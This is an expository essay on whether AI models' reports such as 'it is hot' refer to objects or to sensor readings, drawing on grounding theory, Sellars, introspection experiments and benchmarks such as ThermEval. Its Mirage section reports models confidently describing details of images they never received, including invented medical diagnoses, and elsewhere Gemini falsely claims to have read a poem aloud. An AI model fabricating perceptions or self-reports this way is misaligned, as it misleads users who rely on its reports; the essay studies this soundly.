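Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply theories of this kind to language models. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary finds each unfamiliar string of symbols defined by more unfamiliar symbols. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but the difficulty is similar because its vectors seem to connect only to other vectors.

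Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it represents. The other four connect it with sensory and motor representations, other words, what another speaker means, or a store of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding explains how a representation is about the world, since each of the others connects one representation with another.

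They support this with a thought experiment in which implants record everything that millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "hot" with an enormous range of sensations and movements. But like a language model, it is still trained to predict the next piece of data, so the sensory connections alone don't establish that any of its states is about hot things. A model given one thermal camera would have far fewer such connections.

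The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Training on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mostly to fine-tuning for the second, meaning further training towards goals such as factual accuracy. If training keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers, the reason it was kept depends on how the world is.

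Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot to translate commands doesn't ground the model's words either. They find newer vision-language-action models more interesting, because these learn from images, language, and the robot's body position and movements together. Some internal states survive that training because they help the robot act successfully.

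In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that people also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work well, and asked what makes a neural network different. A teleosemantic theory can accept that a thermostat has a very simple representation. By Dretske's argument, the difference is that a thermostat with one sensor is like the bacterium with its magnet, while a system that combines many signs of heat more plausibly represents the heat itself.

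Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. The distality problem gives one reason for doubt. The kettle and the reading are both causally related to H, and training may favour H for carrying information about either. So a model could meet the two conditions and still represent only its input. Whether it does depends on what training rewarded.

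### What training on captions selects for

Many vision-language models learn from photographs with captions that people wrote. Training makes the caption's words more probable given the photograph, so it keeps internal states that help predict what people write.

People's captions show constancy. Someone who photographs a white wall at dusk will probably write "a white wall", although the pixels are blue-grey. Over millions of photographs, the pixels that show white things vary widely while the word "white" stays the same. A state that tracks the wall's colour will therefore predict captions better than one that tracks a particular pixel value. The variation in conditions during training also satisfies Balthazar's point about history.

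On the other hand, training doesn't compare the model's output with the object itself, so if people make a consistent mistake, the model learns it. People may write "a hot cup of coffee" under photographs of coffee that has gone cold, and a model trained on many such captions will learn what sort of cup people call hot. One could conclude that the internal state's function is to track what people would write.

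On Neander's theory, that conclusion is premature. A state's content has to be among its causes, and a new photograph may have no caption when the model receives it. Roche and Sober exclude future events from the content of perceptual states for a similar reason. The captions helped determine which states survived training, but the candidates for what a state represents are the cup, the light and the pixels. The training history supports the cup when the property is colour, because the captions depended on the cup's colour. It supports the cup much less when the property is temperature, because most people who write captions can't feel the cup.

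The labels matter in the same way for a system that learns to report heat from thermal images. If engineers generate the labels by applying a threshold to the camera's own readings, a state that tracks the reading gets a perfect score, and nothing in the training favours a state that tracks the object. If a technician instead measures each kettle with a contact thermometer, and the kettles vary in finish and sit in several rooms, a state can do well only by making some allowance for material and reflections. This is a good reason to say that training gave the state the function of tracking heat. A sceptic may reply that the state tracks what the contact thermometer would read. Engineers could weaken that reply by taking the labels from several kinds of instrument, which applies Dretske's argument to the labels.

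### Constancy tests on vision-language models

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge an object's properties consistently when its image varies. They ran 236 experiments on 155 models, according to their abstract, though their methods section describes 253. The questions were about colours under different lighting, sizes at different distances and shapes from different angles, such as a round plate that appears as an ellipse in the picture. Most of the material was photographs and videos, with some images from classic psychology experiments and five AI-generated images. The models answered without seeing example questions.

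| | Colour | Shape | Size | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 58.8% | 72.3% | 58.4% | not given |
| o1 | 82.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 78.8% |

Sun and colleagues label each model's score in each domain as an estimate of ability. The scores match the overall accuracies if the test had 50 questions on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size, so they are almost certainly percentages of correct answers. If so, about two thirds of the test was on size. The text also mentions scores above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which don't match the overall figures in the paper's table.

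Models with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored about 12 percentage points higher on average, though parameter count explained only 28% of the variation between models. Results for shape also differed fairly clearly from those for colour and size. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can recognise shapes with simple geometric shortcuts, but must allow for the lighting to judge colour and need some representation of depth to judge size.

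The study compares the models' pattern with the way constancy develops in infants, but it reports no human scores on the same questions. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the average colour score of 58.8% reflects a weakness in the models and how much it reflects difficult or unclear questions. The list of 155 models counts some twice, once with images and once with video. The newest date from early 2025, and current models may well do better.

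A model can give a correct answer without constancy. It might call a wall at dusk white just because most walls in its training captions were white. Sun and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether models are really insensitive to physical changes or only reproduce regularities in their data. A program that outputs "hot" for every input is perfectly constant, but its output is useless because it doesn't depend on the object's temperature.

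A better test would pair two kinds of question. In one, the object stays the same and the input changes, as with a white wall in sunlight and at dusk. In the other, the object changes and the local input stays the same, as with a white wall in dim light and a grey wall in bright light. A model that relies on its expectations about walls will fail the second kind, and a model that reads off pixel values will fail both. The thermal version would use polished and enamelled kettles with the same reading, along with photographs that show their finish. Success on both kinds would be good evidence that something in the system combines the reading with other information to track the object's temperature. It wouldn't identify the state that tracks the temperature, or show that the tracking happens in the model rather than in the camera's software.

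### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have begun to look for these states inside models. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models (2026)* reports that in three vision-language models, a single vector for a colour could change the colour that the model reported for objects of many shapes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the internal state and the answer changed with it. Vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape also separated cleanly by colour and by shape. These results suggest that the models represent "red" separately from "square" or "round".

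The result doesn't establish whether the vector for red stands for a red surface or for red pixels, because the two usually occur together in pictures. To separate them, an experimenter could show the model a white mug under red light and a red mug under white light, adjusted so that the mugs' pixels match, and measure how strongly each image activates the vector. If only the red mug activated the vector, and adding the vector made the model call the white mug red, the model would have an internal state that tracks the surface's color and influences its answer.

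Work on text models gives a reason not to judge internal states by answers alone. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models (2026)* compared the models' representations of colours with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The similarity was greatest in the middle layers and mostly faded in later ones. The proposed explanation is that later layers are used to choose the next word, which depends less on how similar colours look. Similarly, a thermal system might represent a kettle's temperature fairly accurately in its middle layers and lose some of that information before it outputs "hot" or "not hot".

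These colour results concern the relations among colours, which a model can learn from text without perceiving any particular coloured object. A map of temperatures inside a model would be just as inconclusive, because readings have the same order as the temperatures they measure. To find a state that tracks the object, an experimenter has to vary the object and the reading independently and check which one the state tracks.

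An internal state may not exactly track either the object or the reading. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' representations may not line up with human concepts, because models learn under different pressures. For example, a network trained on thermal images of kitchens might develop a state that responds to bright, pan-shaped patches rather than to heat or high readings in general. That state would usually lead to the right word, but it would fail on a hot brick because a brick isn't shaped like a pan.

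## Whether a model can tell "it is hot" from "it reads hot"

A model would usually say "hot" whether its internal state tracked the kettle's heat or the thermometer's reading. A speaker who distrusts the thermometer can say "it reads hot" instead of "it is hot". If a model switches between these sentences according to whether it has reason to distrust the thermometer, that is evidence about whether its "it is hot" refers to the kettle or the reading.

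### How people learn to say "looks"

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars describes John, a necktie seller who learned colour words in the usual way but has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. After his shop gets electric lighting, John offers a customer, Jim, a tie he calls green. Jim takes him outside, where John sees that the tie is blue. Jim points out that ties don't change colour when they leave a shop, and that nobody can see what isn't so. The next time John picks up the tie indoors, he stifles the impulse to say "it is green" and says "it is blue", which he has inferred rather than seen. Later he learns to say "it looks green, but take it outside and see".

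According to Sellars, the experience of seeing a green tie involves the claim that the tie is green. Someone who says "John sees that the tie is green" attributes this claim to John's experience and endorses it. Someone who says "The tie looks green to John" attributes the claim without endorsing it, and someone who says it "merely looks green" rejects it. On this account, John has not learned to report a new and safer fact about how the tie looks. "Green" means the same in all three statements, so nobody can understand "looks green" without understanding "is green", which requires knowing the conditions in which to check a colour.

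A speaker can also endorse only part of a claim. Someone who says "the tree looks bent" accepts that there is a tree, but someone who says "there looks to be a bent tree over there" does not commit even to that. Similarly, saying "the kettle seems hot" assumes there is a kettle, so a speaker who suspects that someone injected the reading should say only that there seems to be something hot there.

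"Reads" differs slightly from "looks". A display is a physical thing, so "the camera reads 80" is a full claim about the world, and a speaker who mistakes an 8 for a 3 gets it wrong. A child who knows the digits can make that claim without understanding heat. But "it reads hot" requires understanding heat, as hot\* did on the data view, because any explanation of what counts as a hot reading has to start from hot things.

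### Whether "looks" reports anything

Robert Brandom finds two requirements in Sellars's account of observation, as deVries and Coates explain in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*. A speaker needs a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, for example by saying "red" when something red is in view. The speaker must also commit to a claim that others can ask them to justify and that can serve as a reason for further claims. A program that prints "hot" for every figure above 50 has a reliable disposition but makes no commitment, because it can't defend its output or infer anything from it. A language model can at least continue with "so use a cloth" and give the reading as its reason when asked.

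For Brandom, someone who says "it looks red" expresses a disposition to say that it is red, without committing to that claim. This would explain why people are so rarely wrong about how things look to them, since on this account they haven't claimed anything.

DeVries and Coates object that sentences about how things look can be false. A psychology student who misremembers the conditions for a visual illusion, and says that a figure looks a certain way under those conditions, is mistaken. People also reason from how things look, as in "it looks scarlet, so it looks red". They also object that Brandom compares "the apple is red" directly with "the apple looks red", as if they differed only in how much the speaker endorses. On Sellars's account, "the apple is red" is about an apple, while "it looks red to me" and "I see that it is red" are both about someone's experience. DeVries and Coates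 add that this experience has a sensory component, which Brandom's two ingredients leave out.

They seem right about Sellars, who wrote that "looks green to me now" reports a fact about his experience. The dispute also affects what a model can truthfully say. If "looks hot" only avoids committing the speaker to "is hot", any model that can withhold "is hot" can use the phrase properly. If "looks hot" reports an experience, a model without experiences says something false about itself when it outputs "it looks hot to me". "It reads hot" avoids this problem because a reading doesn't have to be part of anyone's experience.

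### The withdrawal test

Sellars's story suggests a test. A model receives a camera reading of 80 °C for a kettle and outputs "it is hot". Someone then tells it that the camera adds 50 degrees to every reading. A speaker who was describing the kettle should withdraw "it is hot", because the kettle is probably at about 30 °C, but should still accept that the camera reads 80. A speaker who meant only that the reading was above 50 has no reason to withdraw it, because the reading is still 80.

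A model that gives way to a single correction may only be agreeing with the user, which Davidson wouldn't count as judgement, so a better test mixes several kinds of news. This is how a speaker who reports on objects should respond:

| What the speaker learns | "It is hot" | "The camera reads 80" | "The number I was given is 80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera adds 50 degrees | withdraw | keep | keep |
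| A cook has touched the kettle and found it cold | withdraw | keep | keep |
| Someone unplugged the camera and typed in the number | withdraw | withdraw | keep |
| The camera has a new stand | keep | keep | keep |

The shiny kettle is the reverse case. If the model outputs "it is not hot" because the reading is 29 °C, and then learns that the kettle is polished steel, it should retract the sentence. If it also has the room temperature and the usual range of emissivities for polished metal, it can work out that the kettle is probably above 50 °C.

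If a model passed the test, its use of "it is hot" would depend on evidence about the kettle, even when that evidence left the number unchanged. This would be strong evidence against the data view of that model's reports, but it wouldn't settle which kettle "this" refers to.

However, a model could pass by imitating people. Its training text includes many conversations in which someone learns that a thermometer is broken and takes back what they said. A text-only model that receives the whole story in words could fill in the table without ever having had a camera. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could take over another model's conversation history and act as if it had been there from the start. So a second model could withdraw the first model's report that "it is hot" without ever having received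 the thermal image.

John also learned to say "looks green" from the people around him, so learning from others isn't itself a defect. But a model may have learned only which reply usually follows which report of a faulty sensor, and would then fail in a situation unlike anything in its training text. To test this, an experimenter could invent an instrument whose numbers fall as things get hotter, or announce the fault before giving any readings. They could also score a robot's actions. Suppose its camera adds 50 degrees and its gripper can't safely hold anything above 50 °C. The robot should pick up a pan that reads 80 and leave one that reads 120. If it got this right with unfamiliar faults, it would be using the correction to work out the pans' temperatures rather than just repeating a learned reply.

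### Reports on the object, the input and the processing

The table's columns separate reports on the object from reports on the input. A model can also make claims about its own processing, such as "I was going to answer 'hot' before the reading arrived" or "the word 'kettle' affected my answer more than the number did", and only these claims are introspective. "The number I was given is 80" is not introspective, though the "I" may make it sound that way, because anyone who opens the log can read the same number.

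In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe a case that fits a model with a thermometer well. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly about their own body, but they learned the answer from an instrument that the experimenter could read too. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

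Reports on the input can still be wrong. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested whether 11 models could track which input a piece of information came from. To answer a question about "the image", a model has to connect that word with the actual image and not with text elsewhere in the prompt. The models used both syntactic and semantic signals to do this, and the semantic signals tended to outweigh the syntactic ones when the kinds of input were statistically very different. If this carries over to sensors, a model asked what the camera reads might give a figure from the user's message because it looks like a camera reading.

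### A model that infers its own sampling temperature

Some of the best-known experiments on introspection in language models concern sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with heat. It is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model has no direct access to this setting, and developers don't train the model to detect it.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was low or high. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because they define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes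 an internal state and is causally linked to it. Here the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style.

Comșa and Shanahan didn't count another of Gemini's self-reports as introspection. After Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants, it described its creative process and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing so, and they conclude that it was mimicking the way people describe writing.

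Their paper gives examples but no success rates. Song and colleagues ran a larger version with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperature settings from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs of each. The models nearly always judged the temperature "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature behind its own sentences and other models' sentences. The models did no better than guessing, and they were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models.

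So the models were interpreting their own sentences, much as the woken sleeper reads the thermometer, and did so poorly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also reports a negative result, for questions about models' knowledge of language with no extra training for the task.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state directly to test whether the model could report a state that isn't visible in its output. Lindsey, of Anthropic, recorded the internal activity of the company's Claude models as they processed "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activity for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents dust. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the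 vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

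Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing the difference between input and processing. While the models read a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, at the same positions. When asked to repeat the sentence, the models could copy it word for word, and when asked what word they were thinking about, they could name something related to bread. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. With strong injections, though, the models no longer kept the two separate. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model wrote that there was a faint speck of dust.

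Lindsey also requires that an introspective report come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state, such as "a thought about dust", and not just from a tendency to say "dust". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in an openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation with fixed wording, then removed the injection before asking about it. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how such introspection could work, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Measurements inside the network showed a strong signal that mostly faded in the last few layers, so the model's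 "no" was poor evidence that the information was missing.

The prompt's wording affected accuracy in odd ways, however. A vague question preceded by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that someone had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't identify the kind of change it was detecting.

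### Confusing an injected concept with something seen

These introspection experiments all used text alone. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six vision-language models. They believe theirs is the first study of its kind. They gave each model a picture and asked it to name the main object, report whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the injected concept as a thought and did not also list it as visible.

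With a plain grey picture, Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 34.7% of trials, and it reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. An injection might just make the model more likely to say a word, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. Under strict word matching, Gemma named the concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when asked about thoughts. Four other models showed no such advantage, and a fifth, LLaVA, didn't follow the instructions for this comparison.

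Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object, so its success depended on there being little to see. Stronger injections also moved the concept from the "thought" answer to the "seen" answer. At the lowest strength, Gemma never listed the concept as visible, but at four times that strength it did so in 51% of trials. Removing the one sentence in the prompt that said an injected thought was separate from the picture raised the rate of such errors from 23% to 65%.

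The results for the visual pathway are the most relevant to sensors. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept at the positions that carry the picture, about a third of the way through the network, Gemma reported the object as visible in almost half of trials and hardly ever reported an injection. Random disturbances at the same positions could lead it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could thus detect that something was wrong with its visual input, but rarely did so when the change amounted to a recognisable object. When asked to caption real photographs in one sentence, it also mentioned the injected object in 87% of captions, though the object wasn't in the photographs.

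The Gemma experiment resembles the injected reading, except that the false signal was added inside the model. When the camera is unplugged and 90 is typed in, the false signal enters before the model's input, so nothing in the model could reveal it. In the Gemma experiment, the picture was accurate, so a model that could tell its input from its own processing could have avoided the mistake. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concrete nouns such as "dog", and "hot" may not behave the same way. But their result is a reason to doubt a vision-language model that insists it really sees a hot pan. It is also a reason to prefer the withdrawal test to asking a model about its own workings, since a model can take back "it is hot" when it learns of a fault, even if it can't detect the fault itself.

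### Whether an accurate report shows that anything is felt

Someone can read an oven thermometer through the glass door and say "it reads 200" without feeling any heat. They need to see the display, just as a model needs access to its input. A short program that prints "the sensor reads" followed by the current figure has that access, and few people would take its accuracy as a sign of feeling. The same goes for a model that passes the withdrawal test, although the test also requires the model to reason about kettles and faulty cameras.

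On deVries and Coates's reading, a person who says "It looks hot to me" is reporting an experience with a sensory component. But a model can learn the sentence from people who had such experiences, as Gemini learned to write about reading a poem aloud, so the sentence is weak evidence that the model has them too.

Accurate introspection wouldn't settle the matter either. Comșa and Shanahan separate the cognitive steps that lead to a self-report from what a state feels like, and attribute only those steps to language models. Lindsey also leaves subjective experience aside. In some trials Opus 4.1 described an emotional response to the injected concept, but the experiment could confirm only that it had detected and named the concept.

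Failing these tests also wouldn't show that a system feels nothing. A toddler who touches a radiator can feel its heat well before learning to say that something only seems hot.

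## Checking a report against the object and against the data

A model may retract "it is hot" whenever it should and still be wrong about half the kettles it describes. Finding out how often its reports are right requires an object check or a data check. An object check might use a contact thermometer in the kettle's water. Anyone with the log of the model's input can do a data check without access to the kettle.

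In the table, "hot" means above 50 °C. A report counts as right about the reading if it would be true as a sentence about the reading.

| | Right about the reading | Wrong about the reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the object** | An enamelled kettle at 90 °C reads 87 °C, and the model outputs "this object is hot" | The shiny kettle at 90 °C reads 29 °C, and the model outputs "this object is hot" |
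| **Wrong about the object** | The shiny kettle at 90 °C reads 29 °C, and the model outputs "this object is not hot" | An enamelled kettle at 90 °C reads 87 °C, and the model outputs "this object is not hot" |

A model that calls the shiny kettle hot despite the low reading may have allowed for the polish, or it may call every kettle hot because people mostly write about kettles that have just boiled. One report can't show which, but a model that calls every kettle hot would be wrong about a polished kettle full of cold water.

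### Why most cases can't separate the views

When the object and the reading agree, a report passes both checks or fails both. Let $A_o$ be the share of a model's yes/no reports that pass the object check and $A_r$ the share that pass the data check. Let $d$ be the share of cases in which the object and the reading disagree about "hot", and $q$ the share of those cases in which the report sides with the object. Then

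$$A_o - A_r = d\,(2q-1)$$

Cases where the object and the reading agree add nothing to the difference. In every other case, a yes/no report matches exactly one of them, so the difference is $d\,q - d\,(1-q)$.

Suppose a test has 1,000 kettles and the reading is misleading for 20 of them, so $d$ is 0.02. A model that follows the readings perfectly scores 100% on the data check and 98% on the object check. For a model that follows the kettles perfectly, the two scores are reversed. If none of the readings is misleading, the two scores are identical whatever the model does, and testing more such kettles can't show which one it follows.

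An experimenter can do much better with four objects: a hot enamelled kettle, a cold enamelled kettle, the shiny kettle at 90 °C, and the cool pan that reflects a hob. A model whose reports match the readings passes all four data checks and two object checks, while one whose reports match the objects passes all four object checks and two data checks. A model that always outputs "hot" passes two of each.

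Results like these show what the reports track, meaning what they vary with, but don't by themselves show what the reports refer to. As with the nurse's broken thermometer, a report can track a display and be about something else. So if a model follows the reading every time, both views predict the same words. On the data view, the words can be interpreted as true claims about numbers, and on the direct view, as false claims about kettles that the model made because it relied on a bad instrument.

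If the model's reports match the object rather than the data, the result is more informative. A defender of the data view would have to say that the model keeps making false claims about its readings that happen to be true of the kettles, which is hard to believe. But the result wouldn't decide between direct reference and causal descriptivism, since the kettle can be the referent under either theory. It also wouldn't show that the model refers to anything, because the output of a simple program with good emissivity correction would match the object too.

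### ThermEval

ThermEval, by Shrivastava and colleagues, tests models on seven tasks using about 55,000 questions about thermal images. Models first had to tell thermal images from ordinary photographs, then do it again with the thermal images recoloured. They also counted people in road scenes and read the colour bar that shows which colours stand for which temperatures. In the other three tasks, they compared or ranked the temperatures of foreheads, noses and chests, estimated the temperature at a point or over part of a body, and estimated body temperatures again with the camera at 2, 6 and 10 feet.

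The road scenes came from two public collections that contain no temperature data. For the other tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues took more than 1,000 images of 35 adults in offices, laboratories and parks, using a camera that records a temperature for each of its 256 × 192 pixels.

Most recent models recognised thermal images and read the colour bar almost perfectly, but some made large errors. MiniCPM-V 2.6, for example, misread the bottom of the scale by about 80 degrees on average. The table gives results for people, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (from late 2025), and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL, before and after extra training on ThermEval's questions.

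| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people has the hotter forehead, nose or chest (chance: 50%) | 84% | 74% | 44% | 58% |
| Rank one person's forehead, nose and chest (chance: 17%) | 54% | 61% | 32% | 56% |
| Temperature at a marked point, average error | 2.73 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.88 °C | 1.55 °C |
| Temperature of a body part, average error | 2.04 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.14 °C | 1.03 °C |
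| The same at 6 feet, average error | 1.20 °C | 0.74 °C | 0.93 °C | 0.49 °C |

The best model estimated temperatures more accurately than humans did but was worse at judging which of two people was warmer. Adding a paragraph to the prompt explaining how thermal images work helped some models recognise such images, but did little to improve their temperature estimates and sometimes made them worse.

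Small errors on body parts are weak evidence that a model used the image. ChartGemma, a model for reading charts, called every recoloured thermal image an ordinary photograph, yet its estimates for body parts at the three distances were out by only 1.0 to 1.2 °C, slightly better than people's. When the question gave the coordinates of a point, which could be anywhere in the middle of the scene, its average error was almost 14 °C. Body temperatures vary little, so a model can keep its errors small by always giving the same plausible answer. Shrivastava and colleagues found that MiniCPM and a small version of InternVL sometimes ignored the image and answered 37 °C, the textbook temperature of the human body. The surface of a clothed or bare body part is usually cooler than that, and in one example from the dataset the average was about 32 °C. In such cases, 37 °C is wrong for both the reading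 and the skin, though it may be close to the person's internal temperature.

ThermEval is a data check, because its correct answers come from the camera. For a point, software looked up the value the camera had recorded for that pixel. For a body part, three annotators drew outlines and software averaged the camera's values inside them. The wording of some questions fits this, since a question about the temperature of a body part "according to the image" is a request for a reading report.

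For bare skin the difference hardly matters. For a forehead at 34 °C in a room at 20 °C, with skin's emissivity of 0.98, the idealised law gives a reading only about a quarter of a degree too low. The camera's accuracy of ±1 °C matters more. After training, Qwen2.5-VL's average error at 6 feet was about half that, so the model matched the camera's readings more closely than the camera is specified to match the person's temperature. The chest is less simple, because the annotators' "chest" ran from the neck to the waist, which on a dressed person is mostly shirt. But the images contain nothing as reflective as a polished kettle, so $d$ is close to zero and a high score can't show whether a model's reports track people's temperatures or the pixel values.

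Varol and colleagues also checked answers about air and comfort against the data, and they describe the smart environment as "primarily" a source of data. They set the right answers by applying thresholds to sensor values. In one of their examples, air counts as good up to 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide and as very poor above 1,400. If someone breathed on the sensor, "the air in this room is very poor" would count as correct even if the air in the rest of the room was fresh.

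Turning ThermEval into an object check would require measuring the same things with a contact thermometer and including objects whose surfaces cause wrong camera readings. That work is slow, which is probably why data checks are much more common.

### Taking the picture away

A report can pass both checks without depending on the input, because the model can guess correctly. The obvious control is to ask the model the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as $M(x,q)$ and $M(\emptyset,q)$, where $x$ is the image and $q$ the question. If the answers differ across many questions, the image has affected them. If they are the same, the image may or may not have had an effect, since the image and the model's expectations can both lead to the same answer.

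In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to seven models from 2025 without supplying any images. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, inventing such things as number plates and expiry dates. When the prompt also contained the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, when asked 200 times to diagnose a patient from a missing medical image, often named serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

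If a thermal image fails to upload, a model may well still output "the kettle shows a bright area near the base, so it is hot". The sentence may even be true, but it isn't a perceptual report, because it isn't based on any sensor input. A reader couldn't tell this from the wording.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four of the models on six standard tests of visual understanding. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. Chance accounts for part of this. On a test with only yes/no questions, random guessing gets 50%, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing. But chance can't explain everything. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. It beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions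 and answer options evidently contained enough patterns for the model to infer the answers.

GPT-5.1 also did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and told it to guess. On one broad academic test, it scored higher in 23 of 30 subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, and higher in only five when told to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image, and picks up on cues it would otherwise ignore. They infer this from the scores and haven't identified a mechanism. A control that tells a model to guess therefore underestimates how well it can do without the image.

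Finally, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut a microscopy test from 1,042 questions to 240, and the models' scores with images fell from 61–69% to 15–23%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. The procedure is harsh because it also discards questions that a model guessed by luck but could have answered from the image, though this is still a poor result for a test meant to measure what models can see in microscope images.

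These results don't show that models never use images, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The result depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested open models on questions generated from the images themselves, and the models did need the images to answer them. It left proprietary models out of that comparison to save money. By 2017, researchers had already noticed that models could answer many questions about pictures from the wording alone, and had begun to rebalance their datasets to prevent it.

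A missing image is also an unusual input, and a model might respond to its absence. Another control supplies an image unrelated to the question. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025) does this in an exam-based test. The thermal version would pair a question about a boiling kettle with an image of a cold one, and a model that still outputs "hot" is describing kettles in general.

Models learn about kettles in general mostly from text. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on facts about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, without giving them any images. In four pairs where a vision-language model was built on a text-only one, training on images raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, but the result makes sense, because people have written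 down which things are rough, loud or hot.

### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

If a dog in a picture has four legs, a model's answer of "four" may come from the picture or from knowledge about dogs. The two sources give different answers if the dog has five legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used pictures altered in this way, for example by adding a leg to animals, a stripe to sports logos or a row to chessboards. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025.

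The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% on the altered ones, and only 2% on those about animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers were what someone who knew the subject but hadn't looked at the picture would say. Telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped. Removing the background raised the average to 38%, which suggests that the familiar setting brings out the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues also report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, from the summer of 2025, behaved similarly. The task isn't trivial, since people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%.

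In a newer study, *CounterCount*, Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models' accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. When the models were wrong, they again mostly gave the usual number. The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 17% to almost 50% doesn't show that models have improved. Models released since may do better on either test.

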